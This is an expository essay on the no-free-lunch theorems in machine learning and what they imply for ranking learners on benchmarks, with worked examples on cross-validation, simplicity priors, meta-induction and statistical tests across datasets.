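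The theorem also applies to choosing the learner that did best on data held back from training, though many people expected such a natural procedure to be exempt. Wolpert's 1996 paper compares this procedure with anti-cross-validation, which runs the same tests but chooses the learner with the largest error. With a fixed list of candidates, each procedure is itself a learner, so both have the same average off-training-set error.

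With only eight kinds of bowl, we can check this in full, using two candidate learners that Wolpert discusses in the 2021 paper. For every unseen input, the majority learner predicts the label that is more common in the training data, and the anti-majority learner predicts the less common one. If the two labels are equally common, both learners choose by coin toss. The training data contain six of the eight kinds, and cross-validation holds back one of the six at a time. The table gives each procedure's error on the two unseen kinds, averaged over all 28 possible choices of training data.

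| How the eight true labels divide | Number of target functions | Error of cross-validation | Error of anti-cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 to 1 | 16 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| 6 to 2 | 56 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 5 to 3 | 112 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 4 to 4 | 70 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| All | 256 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Cross-validation does well when one label dominates and badly when the labels divide evenly. In the even case, a training set with four Ns and two Ts leaves two Ts unseen, and cross-validation picks the majority learner, which wrongly predicts N for both.

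In each row the two errors add up to 1, apart from rounding. Wolpert uses this property to show that anti-cross-validation can do better than a coin toss, and cross-validation worse, under the same problem distribution. This happens, for example, when the eight labels always split 4 to 4. So cross-validation can fail where another method succeeds.

Researchers argued about this result before it appeared in print. In *NFL Summary*, a message to a mailing list for neural-network researchers, and in a follow-up two days later, Hicks (1995) argued that cross-validation is never worse on average than its opposite. Hicks reasoned that both procedures are useless if the target function is noise or has nothing in common with any candidate, and that cross-validation does better if the target has structure that some candidate can pick up. Wolpert replied in the same exchange that this common intuition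 is wrong.

The 4-to-4 row of the table suggests that each was right about a different measure of error. When the labels divide evenly, a classifier that gives every bowl the same label is right about four of the eight kinds. Both procedures therefore have an error of 1/2 if the score covers all eight kinds, as Hicks expected. Cross-validation does worse only if the score leaves out the training inputs. The gap in this row shrinks as the number of possible inputs grows relative to the training set, because seeing a few Ns then hardly changes the proportion of Ts among the rest.

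Zhu and Rohwer (1996), in *No free lunch for cross validation*, used numerical examples to reach the same conclusion as Wolpert, that cross-validation, like any other algorithm, cannot be good for every problem distribution. The theorem is compatible with Sterkenburg and Grünwald's defence of cross-validation as a way of choosing well from a given list of candidates.

Wolpert does not recommend anti-cross-validation and doubts that any scientist would use it. Testing a theory on data that was not used to form it is a large part of the scientific method, and cross-validation is a formal version of this. Wolpert thinks scientists' preference for such tests must correspond to a belief about which target functions are likely, though that belief is hard to state mathematically. Scientists argue about other such beliefs, for example that simple rules are more likely than complicated ones, but nobody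 disputes this one. Wolpert adds that this belief justifies contests in which the organisers score entries on hidden test data.

Hidden test data keep contestants from memorising the answers or tuning their entries to them. If a contest uses a single dataset, the unstated assumption only has to cover new examples of the same problem. Using results from a suite of datasets to predict performance on other datasets also requires an assumption about how problems resemble one another, which keeping the test labels secret does not support.

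### Unequal wins behind equal averages

Two learners with equal average error can still differ greatly on particular problems. In the 2021 paper, Wolpert lists three possibilities. The learners may have the same error on every target function. One may do better than random guessing on exactly the functions where the other does worse. Or one may be far better on a few functions while the other is slightly better on many. The last case can produce the head-to-head distinctions mentioned earlier, in which only one of the two learners ever beats the other by a certain margin.

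In the table, cross-validation has the lower error on only 74 of the 256 target functions, but it leads by between 0.5 and 1 on those. Anti-cross-validation has the lower error on the other 182, by 0.11 or 0.43. Each method's leads add up to 42, so the two tie on mean error, but anti-cross-validation is ahead by 182 to 74 on number of wins. Wolpert had suspected something like this, and wrote in the 1995 exchange that if the suspicion was correct, cross-validation is wrong more often than it is right.

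This lopsidedness makes small suites unreliable even when two learners are equally good overall. Suppose A beats B by 18 points on 10 problems out of 100 and loses by 2 points on the other 90, so their means are equal. A suite of five problems picked at random has a 58% chance of missing all 10 problems where A wins, in which case B wins on every problem in the suite. If the suite includes exactly one of the 10, A has the higher mean, but B still wins on the other four problems.

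Whether a head-to-head distinction is a reason to prefer one learner depends on what the user wants. Someone who mainly fears choosing a learner that does far worse than the alternative might prefer cross-validation based on the table alone. Wolpert suggested in 2020 that such distinctions might eventually justify cross-validation. He added a year later that under standard decision theory they give no reason to prefer either method, because someone who minimises expected error looks only at each method's own average error. It is also unclear how common such distinctions are. When Wolpert and Macready raised the question for search algorithms in 1997, they had only a few constructed examples.

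### From theorem to benchmark, premise by premise

The argument that the theorems undermine benchmark comparisons can be written out as follows:

1. Averaged evenly over all target functions, A and B have the same off-training-set error.
2. If A leads on the tested datasets, B must therefore lead on other possible problems.
3. The tested results are compatible with every pattern of winners on the untested datasets.
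4. All these patterns are equally likely.
5. Therefore, the tested results are no guide to who will win on an untested dataset.

Premise 1 is the theorem, and it holds under the conditions given earlier, which some benchmark scores do not meet. Premise 2 follows if A's lead is in off-training-set error, but B's compensating lead may be entirely on problems with random labels that nobody will want to solve. The conclusion follows from premises 3 and 4 alone.

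Premise 3 is true, and it needs no theorem, because five results do not logically imply a sixth. Sterkenburg and Grünwald compare the no-free-lunch results with the first half of Hume's argument about induction, which is that one can suppose without contradiction that past patterns will fail to continue. The second half, that experience cannot show without circularity that they will continue, also applies to benchmarks. Even if earlier benchmark winners usually went on winning, that is also a list of past results, and it supports a prediction only if the next benchmark resembles the earlier ones.

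Premise 4 is the weak point. Wolpert does not claim that evenly weighted averages describe the world, so the theorems do not support the claim that all patterns of winners are equally likely. The premise also assumes the conclusion. Sterkenburg and Grünwald trace this observation to the logician George Boole, who wrote in 1854 about a bag of balls, each as likely to be black as white. On that assumption, the colours of the balls already drawn give no information about the next.

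Treating all possibilities alike can give different answers, depending on which possibilities are treated alike. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz, whose book on induction Wolpert reviews in the 2021 paper, prefers to treat all frequencies as equally likely instead of all patterns. For the eight datasets, every number of wins for A from zero to eight is then equally likely, and after five wins out of five, the probability that A wins the sixth is 6/7. Wolpert objects that statistical physics, which thousands of experiments support, relies on equally likely patterns. It is not obvious what those experiments imply about datasets, which people collect and publish for their own reasons.

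Schurz's assumption and premise 4 also have different implications for the value of more testing. Under premise 4, the chance that A wins the next dataset is 1/2 after five straight wins and still 1/2 after fifty. Under Schurz's assumption, it rises from 6/7 after five wins to 51/52 after fifty. Without premise 4, therefore, the theorems don't support the claim that adding datasets is useless.

A's five wins are still facts about those five datasets. If its leads are large compared with chance variation, they should recur on fresh examples of the same problems. If the target population is just these eight datasets, A wins on most of them whatever the results on the other three.

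Without premise 4, the argument shows only that the tested results can't support a prediction about untested datasets without some assumption that links the two. That assumption may well be true. Wolpert places the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a particular learner does better than random guessing, while Sterkenburg and Grünwald place it on Wolpert, who has given no reason to weight all problems equally. For benchmarks, both demands seem fair. A researcher who predicts that A will win elsewhere should give a reason to think that the other problems are similar, and a critic who puts A's chances at 1/2 should give a reason for that number.

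The linking assumption has to cover the learners as well as the problems. Wolpert and Macready prove a result of this kind for search on a single fixed function. They take two algorithms' runs so far and average over all the algorithms that could have produced them. Continuing with the algorithm that is ahead then works no better on average than continuing with the one behind, whatever the function is. The average includes algorithms that search sensibly at first and then stop, which few people would write. But a learner with the answers to five benchmark datasets built in would win on those five and might lose on a sixth that closely resembled them.

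The assumption can also be modest. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who argued that Hume had confused two claims. Every inference from experience needs some assumption, but it does not follow that they all need the same one, such as the uniformity of nature. Suppose that A has beaten B at predicting readmissions in five hospitals, and a sixth hospital wants to know which to use. It needs to believe only that its patients and records are like those of the other five in the respects that made A win, not that the world in general favours A. Sober accepted that such local assumptions need evidence, which in turn rests on further assumptions. Still, the sixth hospital can compare its records with those of the other five and run both learners on last year's patients.

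## Whether real problems share enough structure to escape the theorems

A common reply to the no-free-lunch theorems is that real problems are not a uniform sample of all possible ones. In 2005, Giraud-Carrier and Provost called this the "weak assumption of machine learning". As Sterkenburg and Grünwald report it, the assumption is that the process that presents people with learning problems makes some problems more likely than others. Giraud-Carrier and Provost's strong assumption is that we also know, at least roughly and perhaps only implicitly, how likely different problems are.

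Hardly anyone disputes the weak assumption that real problems are not uniformly distributed. Wolpert himself wrote in 1996 that non-uniformity is why some algorithms tend to do better than others in the real world. But the assumption is too weak to help a learner. Suppose six of the eight kinds of oatmeal are always N, and a coin toss decides the label of each of the other two. Four of the 256 target functions then have a probability of 1/4 each, and the other 252 have a probability of zero. This distribution is far from uniform, yet no learner that trains on those six kinds can beat a coin toss on the other two. The reply needs a more specific claim about real problems, and the most developed one is that they tend to be simple.

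### Short descriptions

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of 0s and 1s is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, contrast a string of a million 1s, which the phrase "one million ones" describes completely, with the results of a million coin tosses. The string of coin tosses probably has no description much shorter than itself.

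Simple strings, meaning those that a much shorter program can print, are rare. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ programs of at most n − k bits, and each prints at most one string. Since there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, the share that a program at least k bits shorter can print is less than 2¹⁻ᵏ. For k = 11, that is less than one string in a thousand. A target function is also such a string if we write out its labels in a fixed order, so nearly all the functions in the theorems' uniform average are patternless.

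Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, base their reply on this contrast, using the fact that a classifier that predicts probabilities can also compress labels. If it gives the true label probability p, recording that label takes about log₂(1/p) bits, which is 1 bit for p = 0.5 and 0.15 bits for p = 0.9. Anyone who has the inputs, the classifier and this record can recover every label. Suppose a dataset has 100,000 labels of two kinds, and a network that takes 30,000 bits to describe always gives the right label probability 0.9. The labels then take about 45,000 bits, including the network's description, instead of 100,000. If the labels were random, the chance of such a saving would be less than one in 2⁵⁴⁰⁰⁰.

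Read in the other direction, this is a no-free-lunch theorem. If n labels of two kinds are random, then with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier needs an average of at least

1 − (K + 2 log₂ K + log₂(1/δ) + c)/n

bits per label, where K is the length of the classifier's program and c is a small constant. Guessing costs 1 bit per label, so with enough data no classifier of limited size does noticeably better than guessing. Wolpert's theorem is about an average over all datasets, whereas this one covers almost every random dataset individually.

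Goldblum and colleagues then trained networks on tables from the OpenML collection and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs. For most of the tables and both sets of photographs, encoding the labels with the trained network took far fewer bits than listing them directly, even counting the bits needed to describe the network, so the labels were almost certainly not random.

Another experiment used convolutional networks, which look for patterns among neighbouring pixels. The researchers turned rows of tables, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on links, into images with one pixel per feature. Neighbouring pixels in such an image have no special connection, but the networks still predicted well. To explain this, Goldblum and colleagues use a version of the earlier bound for choosing from a list, in which a rule with a K-bit description counts as one of 2ᴷ candidates.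 With probability at least 1 − δ, its error on new data exceeds its training error by at most

√((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

For a 1,000-bit rule and 100,000 examples, the bound on the gap between training and test error is about 6 percentage points at 99% confidence. The bounds for the trained networks came close to their actual test errors, so a preference for simple rules explains most of their success. The bound does not limit how much better another learner might do on the same tables.

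The preference for simple sequences is present even before training. When Goldblum and colleagues gave the language model GPT-2 random parameters, it produced repetitive sequences far more often than coin tosses would. They also tested the trained model GPT-3 on number sequences generated by short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability it assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the formula grew longer, and larger versions of GPT-3 favoured simple sequences more strongly.

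### Simple in which language?

Lattimore and Hutter had earlier turned the preference for simplicity into a problem distribution. They used Ray Solomonoff's prior, in which each extra bit in a program halves the program's weight. They proved that if problems follow this distribution, some learner does better than a coin toss on average. They called this result "extremely weak" because the advantage may be tiny.

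They get a stronger result for a learner that always picks the simplest function that fits its training data. If there are N possible inputs, the training data contains a small, well-spread share θ of them, and the target function has Kolmogorov complexity K, the learner's error is at most roughly 2K/(θN). With K = 500 bits, N = 1,000,000 and θ = 0.1, that is about 1%, leaving constants aside. No computer can run this learner, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general.

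The training data also have to be well spread. In one of their examples, the inputs are the sixteen four-digit binary strings, and the label is the first digit. If the training data are the eight strings that start with 0, all the labels are 0, and the simplest rule that fits is "always 0", which is wrong for all eight remaining strings. Choosing the training strings by coin toss would very likely reveal the true rule. So even on a simple problem, a learner that favours simple rules can do worse than guessing.

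Complexity also depends on the programming language. In Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, the example is a function on the numbers 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps round at 19. We know that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and want to predict f(0). The obvious guess is f(x) = x, which gives 0. But

f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

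fits the three known values equally well, and gives 9. The first function looks simpler to us, but in a language that had the second as a built-in command, the second could be shorter. Any problem distribution can in fact pass for a preference for simplicity, if the language gives the likely functions short names.

A string's complexities in two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant, roughly the length of a translator between the languages. Lattimore and Hutter expect the effect of this difference to disappear in their example when the languages are natural choices and there are more than about 1,000 inputs. On smaller problems it can matter a great deal, because a ten-bit difference in complexity changes a function's prior weight by a factor of about a thousand.

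Ebtekar and colleagues therefore ask of Goldblum's argument, "low complexity relative to what, and why"? They add that past success cannot answer this, for the same reason that a list of earlier contests could not settle which professor would win the next. Nor can evolution favour good predictors unless some ways of predicting were already more common than others in the first generation. They imagine creatures that each compute some function from birth, and survive a day only if they give the right answer for that day's number. If the first generation contains every possible function in equal numbers, the creatures that survive three days have the right answers for those three numbers, but only one in 19 of them survives a new number, the same proportion as if they had guessed.

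A simplicity prior avoids Wolpert's objection that non-uniformity alone favours no particular learner, because it specifies which problems are likely. But any advantage a learner gains this way depends on assuming that prior. Wolpert does not object to such assumptions, and describes the theorems as forcing researchers to look for weak, reasonable ones that a learner can exploit. Goldblum and colleagues think the theorems should play no part in discussions of inductive bias. Their compression results are good evidence of structure in the datasets they tested, but the theorems still explain why some evidence of this kind is necessary.

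Ebtekar and colleagues want to replace simplicity with accessibility. A predictor is accessible if a short program can produce it using everything the observer already has, including software and stored data. Their ideal predictor is a weighted mixture of all such programs. For example, if a mixture gives two predictors a weight of 1/2 each, the probability it assigns to any sequence of labels is at least half of what the better predictor assigns. Halving a probability adds 1 bit to the penalty, so the mixture's total penalty is at most 1 bit more than the better predictor's, however long the sequence is and whatever the world is like.

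One proof shows that a rival can beat the ideal predictor by at most the amount of information about the data that the rival's code contains and the observer lacks, plus a constant. A rival with 50 bits of advance knowledge about 10,000 labels could therefore lead by about 50 bits, or 0.005 bits per label.

This is a strong reason to think that learning from data can be rational without assuming that the world is simple. It does not help choose between two existing learners, because no computer can run the ideal predictor and two practical learners may fall short of it by very different amounts. Ebtekar and colleagues also note that every computable predictor has a rival that confidently predicts the opposite, and in some worlds the rival's lead grows without limit.

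### Two learners that both favour simple rules

If real problems are simple and learners A and B both favour simple rules, both should beat guessing on most problems. That doesn't mean either is better than the other.

Say that A looks for rules that add up the features with different weights, and B looks for rules that split the data at thresholds, such as "older than 60". Both kinds of rule have short descriptions. Let A's error be 10% on problems with a weighted-sum rule and 30% on problems with a threshold rule, and let B's errors be the reverse. If a share s of real problems are of the weighted-sum kind, the average errors in per cent are

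A: 30 − 20s, B: 10 + 20s.

Neither average ever exceeds 30%, compared with 50% for guessing. But A is better only if s is greater than one half, and the fact that both kinds of rule are simple does not determine s.

Some kinds of structure cannot favour either learner. Suzuki and Wang (2025), in *Overfitting has a limitation*, prove a limit on the gap between training error and expected error on new data. The limit is the same for every learner that ignores the order of its examples, however large its model. It depends on the amount of data and on the distribution's Rényi entropy, a measure of how evenly the data are spread over the possible examples. A low entropy therefore protects A and B equally against overfitting. It does not guarantee that either is accurate, since a learner with 40% error in training and 41% on new data has a small gap.

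The simplicity that real problems share supports some coarse rankings of learners. A learner that preferred the most complicated rule that fits the training data would do badly on the datasets that Goldblum and colleagues compressed, and so would one that always reversed a good learner's predictions. Published comparisons rarely include such learners. If A has an error of 10% and B has an error of 12% on a problem with two equally common labels, simplicity may explain why both beat guessing by about 40 points, but their ranking depends on the two-point difference between them.

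Goldblum and colleagues' own paper contains a reversal of this kind. GoogLeNet, a small image network, does better than the larger ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but ViT-B/16 does better on ImageNet, which is by far the largest of the three datasets. The researchers trained both networks and combined their outputs, with a penalty for relying on ViT-B/16. The combination matched the better network in both settings, so users would not need to choose between the two. But the combination is itself a learning algorithm, and anyone choosing among several such combinations would still need to rank them.

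Knowing which problems are likely may not be enough either. *Asymptotic Analysis of Meta-learning as a Recommendation Problem* (Liu and Guyon, 2021) studies how to recommend algorithms when each task is drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Even if this distribution is known perfectly, which amounts to the strong assumption, the paper treats the question of when past tasks improve the recommendation as open. For example, if algorithms A and B each win half of the tasks and nothing visible distinguishes the tasks A wins from those B wins, past results give no reason to recommend one over the other.

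### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald doubt that anyone who uses a learning algorithm relies on a general belief about how learnable the world is. They argue that in many standard methods, as in empirical risk minimisation, the user supplies more than the data. In empirical risk minimisation the user also supplies a list of candidate rules, and in Bayesian methods a set of possible distributions with a prior weight for each. They call any such input a model, and consider a method justified if it does about as well as possible with whatever model the user supplies.

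This justifies a method over its opposite when both use the same model, but two learners in a benchmark usually have different models. For example, one might pick the best rule from a list of small decision trees, and the other might pick the best from a list of weighted sums. Both use the same method, so the guarantee applies equally to both, and which list contains the better rule depends on the problem.

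The approach does offer a way to choose between learners for one problem. Train m learners on half of n examples, and keep the one with the fewest errors on the other half. If all the examples are independent draws from the same source, the expected error of the chosen classifier exceeds that of the best learner, also trained on half the data, by at most

√(ln m / n).

With two learners and 10,000 examples, this is less than one percentage point. Goldblum and colleagues make the same argument for someone who uses 20,000 held-back examples to choose among 100 million models. They calculate that, with a probability of more than 99%, the winner's error on new data will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on those examples. The formula they state gives a smaller figure, about 2.4 points.

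These results concern new examples of the same problem. They greatly weaken the claim that a person must inspect each problem and pick a learner by hand, but they give no reason to expect the learner that does best on one problem to do best on another.

The choice of model still needs a justification, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that this leads back to Hume's original problem. They also consider deep learning a hard case, because a neural network has no clean division between method and model. That is a serious limitation for benchmarks, since many of the learners researchers now compare are neural networks.

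### Schurz and Wolpert on following the winners

Schurz's proposal, called meta-induction, avoids assumptions about the world by combining the predictions of several rival methods, with more weight on those that have done well so far. The mixture of two predictors above works on a similar principle. In the long run, a meta-inductive forecaster does about as well as the best method it draws on, whatever the world is like. Copying only the method with the best record so far is less safe, because if two methods take turns being right, the one currently ahead may be about to be wrong.

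Wolpert replied that every way of combining the rival methods still has an average error of 1/2 when all possible futures are weighted equally. He regards Schurz's results as head-to-head distinctions, which limit how far one method can fall behind another. He also doubts that these results justify what scientists do, because scientists consider only a few theories at a time and seldom switch between them.

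Schurz argues in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* (2023) that Wolpert's averages always lead back to the uniform distribution, even when they are taken over distributions. The uniform distribution assigns probability zero to the set of infinite sequences in which meta-induction beats inferior methods. There are infinitely many such sequences, and they are the ones in which intelligent prediction has a chance of succeeding, so Schurz objects to excluding them from the start.

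In his review of the book, Wolpert wrote that Schurz preferred to treat all frequencies of an outcome as equally likely. Schurz also denies ever expressing this preference, and says it belongs to followers of Laplace. He adds that those who do hold it mean it as a statement about rational belief, so experiments in statistical physics do not refute it.

Schurz and Wolpert also disagree about how to compare cross-validation with its opposite. Schurz accepts that each method wins under some distributions, but points out that neither method in Wolpert's example has access to the other's predictions. A meta-inductive forecaster with access to both sets of predictions would eventually follow whichever method was doing better.

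Schurz is right about the averages, but that does not make benchmark rankings reliable, because the meta-inductive forecaster works without predicting which method will do best on the next problem. It needs a long series of predictions, feedback after each one, and the freedom to change which methods it relies on. A company could use it to route daily forecasts among several models. Someone who installs the top learner from a published ranking makes one choice and may get no feedback for months. Schurz also concedes that the forecaster does slightly worse than the best method over a short run, such as a handful of datasets.

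### General-purpose models

Goldblum and colleagues describe a long shift away from specialised learners. Vision and language systems once used features that experts designed by hand. Neural networks with some built-in assumptions about images or text replaced many of these systems, and transformers, the networks behind current language models, now handle text, images and tables. General-purpose models lead in many fields. This is strong evidence against the popular no-free-lunch argument that every kind of problem needs its own learner.

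The success of language models shows that very different problems share structure that a learner can exploit. This is consistent with the theorems, which allow one learner to do well on every problem that people care about, as long as it does worse on others. It is less clear that the shared structure is simplicity. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing before anyone gives it a new task, and the task often resembles something in that writing. For the purposes of the theorems, this earlier training is part of the model's inductive bias.

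Ebtekar and colleagues collect what they call preliminary evidence that large models roughly approximate universal induction. In one experiment they describe, a network trained only on the output of random programs learned to approximate Solomonoff's method on new sequences. They argue that the artificial data cannot fully explain this result, because training data never determine what a network does with inputs it has not seen, so the network's design must also favour some ways of generalising over others. They leave open how far the design favours short programs in general.

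The theorems came up in a public argument about such models in December 2025. *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?* (Sullivan, 2025) reports that Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that even humans are not really generalists. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* reports that Hassabis accepted that, under the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it has to learn. The two therefore disagreed about how broad a system must be to count as general, not about the theorem.

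A general-purpose model that draws on structure common to many fields can be expected to beat a narrow learner on many problems outside the benchmark, which makes a benchmark ranking of the two safer. Ranking two general-purpose models is harder when they have similar designs and have trained on much of the same text, because they probably exploit most of the same structure. The difference between their scores then comes from whatever they do not share, and only tests on other problems can show whether that difference will persist.

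## What statistics can infer from a sample of datasets

Researchers cannot test two learners on every problem people might use them for, so they test them on a few and infer the rest. Pollsters do something similar when they question a thousand voters to learn about millions. Polling works whatever the voters think, provided the pollsters choose whom to ask at random. The same method would work for learners if researchers chose datasets at random from all the problems people might use them for.

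### Why five datasets are five observations

When a claim is about other problems, each dataset counts as one observation, however many test examples it has. Similarly, a pollster who interviewed five voters for a whole day each would know their opinions precisely but little about the electorate.

Three kinds of chance variation affect A's average lead over B. It depends on which datasets the researcher used, on the random seeds (the numbers that fix a learner's random choices) and on which test examples each dataset contains. If there are J datasets, with r runs and n test examples on each, then

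variance of A's mean lead = (D² + S²/r + E²/n) / J.

D is the standard deviation, or typical variation, of A's true lead across datasets. S and E are the corresponding standard deviations across seeds and across single test examples. More runs shrink only the S term and more test examples only the E term, while more datasets shrink all three terms.

Let D be 5 percentage points, S 1 point and E 32 points. This value of E is about right if one learner is correct and the other wrong on a tenth of the examples. The last column gives the standard error, which is the square root of the variance.

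| Datasets | Runs on each | Test examples in each | Standard error of A's mean lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1,000 | 2.3 points |
| 5 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 2.2 points |
| 20 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.2 points |

Four times as many datasets halve the error here, while a thousand times as many test examples and a hundred times as many runs barely reduce it. *Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (Eimer, Schäpermeier et al., 2025) therefore discusses running fewer repetitions on more benchmarks when the question is whether a method generalises.

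*A Statistical Framework for Hypothesis Testing in Real Data Comparison Studies* (Boulesteix, Hable and colleagues, 2013) derives a two-part version of this split, consisting of the variation of the true difference across datasets and the error in estimating that difference on each dataset. The paper notes that research on error estimation usually deals with the second part. Many researchers treat the variation across datasets as a nuisance, and some exclude datasets that behave unlike the others. Excluding them hides the variation that matters most for a claim about other problems.

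### How random sampling answers the no-free-lunch worry

Suppose a researcher draws 100 datasets at random from a target population of 1,000 and counts A's wins. The chance that A's share of wins in the sample differs from its share in the population by more than 10 percentage points is less than 5%, whichever datasets A wins on. This requires no assumption about target functions, simplicity or whether similar datasets favour the same learner. The random draw links the tested datasets to the untested ones, which the list of past contests between the two professors could not do.

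This is compatible with the theorems. If all patterns of winners are equally likely, A wins about half of the 1,000 datasets in nearly every pattern, so nearly all samples contain about 50 wins. A sample with 70 or more wins would occur about four times in 100,000 draws.

Wolpert could still object, as he does to the guarantees of learning theory, that the 5% is the method's failure rate over all the samples the researcher might have drawn, and the researcher has only one. Someone who was sure that all patterns are equally likely would attribute the 70 wins to luck and still give A an even chance on each untested dataset. Concluding from this one sample that A probably wins on most of the population requires some prior belief about how often A might win.

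The prior belief needed to generalise from a sample of datasets can be weak. If every win rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely beforehand, 70 wins on 100 sampled datasets leave a chance of less than one in 10,000 that A wins on less than half of the population. The belief that all patterns of wins and losses are equally likely is much stronger than it looks. For a population of 1,000 datasets, it implies a 95% chance that A's win rate lies between about 47% and 53%, before anyone has run a test.

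### Counting wins

The simplest test across datasets is the sign test, which uses only which algorithm won on each dataset. If A and B each win on half of the population, every dataset in a random sample is like a fair coin toss. The p-value is the chance, under that assumption, of a result at least as lopsided as the observed one. For five wins out of five, it is the chance of five heads or five tails, 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625.

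A two-sided sign test on five datasets can never give a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. Demšar's table of thresholds for this test nevertheless lists five wins out of five as significant at that level. For small suites, the listed thresholds match a one-sided test, which considers only results in A's favour and halves the p-value.

A confidence interval is more informative, because it shows which win rates in the population are compatible with the result. For seven wins in ten, the lower end is the win rate at which seven or more wins would have a probability of 2.5%. The upper end is the win rate at which seven or fewer wins would have that probability.

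| A's wins | Two-sided p-value | 95% interval for A's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0.0625 | 48% to 100% |
| 7 of 10 | 0.34 | 35% to 93% |
| 14 of 20 | 0.12 | 46% to 88% |
| 70 of 100 | 0.00008 | 60% to 79% |

The last three rows have the same observed win rate, but the researcher can rule out that B wins more often only in the row with 100 datasets. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many datasets.

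### Using the size of each win

The sign test treats a win by ten points like a win by a tenth of a point. For comparing two learners, Demšar recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which gives larger differences more weight. A worked example compares plain C4.5 with a version that tunes one setting, the minimum number of training examples at each end point of the tree. It uses 14 datasets, and the test proceeds as follows:

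1. Subtract one learner's score from the other's on each dataset.
2. Rank the 14 differences by size, ignoring which learner won. The smallest gets rank 1 and the largest rank 14, and equal differences share their ranks.
3. Add up the ranks of the tuned version's wins, and separately those of its losses. Split the ranks of tied datasets between the two sums.
4. Compare the smaller sum with a published threshold.

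The tuned version's largest win, on a dataset about lymph nodes, adds 14 to its sum, and its largest loss adds 7 to the other sum. The sums are 93 and 12. If neither learner were better, each rank would be equally likely to land in either sum, and the smaller sum would be 21 or less at most 5% of the time. Since 12 is below 21, the difference is significant at the 5% level.

The better-known t-test uses the raw differences, so one extreme dataset can distort its result. With fewer than about 30 datasets, it also requires the differences to follow a bell curve, which can rarely be checked in such a small sample. Demšar compared the tests on a thousand random draws of ten datasets from a pool of forty. The Wilcoxon test found significant differences more often than the t-test in almost all cases, and the sign test found the fewest.

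With more than two learners, testing every pair separately produces false alarms. Seven learners make 21 pairs, and at the 5% level about one pair would look different by chance even if all seven were equally good. Demšar therefore recommends starting with the Friedman test, which checks whether the average ranks differ more than chance would explain. For k learners on N datasets, with average ranks R₁ to Rₖ, the statistic is

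χ² = 12N/(k(k + 1)) × [ΣRⱼ² − k(k + 1)²/4].

Demšar applies the test to four versions of C4.5 on the same 14 datasets. The plain version has an average rank of 3.143 and the tuned one 2.000. A version that tunes a different setting averages 2.893, and one that tunes both settings averages 1.964. If all were equally good, each would average about 2.5. The formula gives 9.28, and a correction that makes the test less cautious,

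F = (N − 1)χ² / (N(k − 1) − χ²),

gives 3.69. The threshold is 2.85, so the four versions are not all equivalent.

A follow-up test, named after Nemenyi, looks for the pairs that differ. Two learners differ significantly if their average ranks are further apart than

q × √(k(k + 1)/(6N)),

where q comes from a table and is 2.569 for four learners. The critical gap is 1.25, but the best and worst versions are only 1.18 apart. The tests therefore show that some versions differ without showing which. If the researcher had planned only to compare plain C4.5 with the three others, a less strict threshold would apply, and the best version would just pass it. García and Herrera (2008) later proposed more powerful procedures for comparing all pairs.

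Nemenyi's formula also requires more datasets when more learners are compared. To distinguish two learners whose average ranks differ by one place, a researcher needs about 22 datasets if the comparison includes four learners and 184 if it includes ten.

### The probability that one learner is better

People often misread a p-value of 0.01 as a 99% probability that A is better. *Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2016) gives this as its main reason for abandoning significance tests. It also objects that two different learners are never exactly equal, so with enough datasets any difference becomes significant, however small. But a non-significant result doesn't show that the learners are equally good.

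Their alternative is a Bayesian analysis, which starts from a weak prior belief and computes how probable each conclusion is given the results. They count two learners as practically equivalent if their accuracies differ by less than one percentage point. A Bayesian version of the signed-rank test then gives the observed datasets random weights, and each set of weights represents one population that might have produced them. For each simulated population, the test finds which of three outcomes is most likely: the first learner is better by more than a point, the second is better by more than a point, or they are equivalent. It repeats this 150,000 times, and the probability of an outcome is the share of populations in which that outcome is the most likely.

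On 54 datasets, the ordinary Wilcoxon test finds a highly significant difference between the decision-tree learner J48 and a variant called J48 grafted. The differences are consistent but tiny, so the Bayesian test gives a probability of almost 1 that the two are practically equivalent. For AODE and hidden naive Bayes, two relatives of the naive Bayes classifier, the Wilcoxon p-value of 0.65 permits no conclusion, while the Bayesian test gives a probability of 0.96 that they are practically equivalent.

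Benavoli and colleagues prefer a more elaborate method, a hierarchical model. It assumes that A's true leads on different datasets come from one bell-shaped distribution with heavy tails, and that each measured lead differs from the true one by random error. The model can therefore separate variation between datasets from measurement error and give noisy results less influence, and it also predicts A's lead on an unseen dataset.

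The two methods can give very different probabilities. The Bayesian signed-rank test gives a probability of 0.91 that AODE is practically better than J48. The hierarchical model gives 0.46, slightly less than the 0.51 it gives for practical equivalence. Like the older tests, both methods treat the 54 datasets as independent draws from one population.

### How many datasets are enough

Boulesteix and colleagues state the assumptions of these tests more carefully than most. Someone who proposes a new learner makes a claim about an area of application, such as diagnosis from gene activity. In their framework, the datasets are random draws from that area, each with its own size and relation between inputs and labels. The hypothesis is that learner A has a lower expected error over such draws than learner B.

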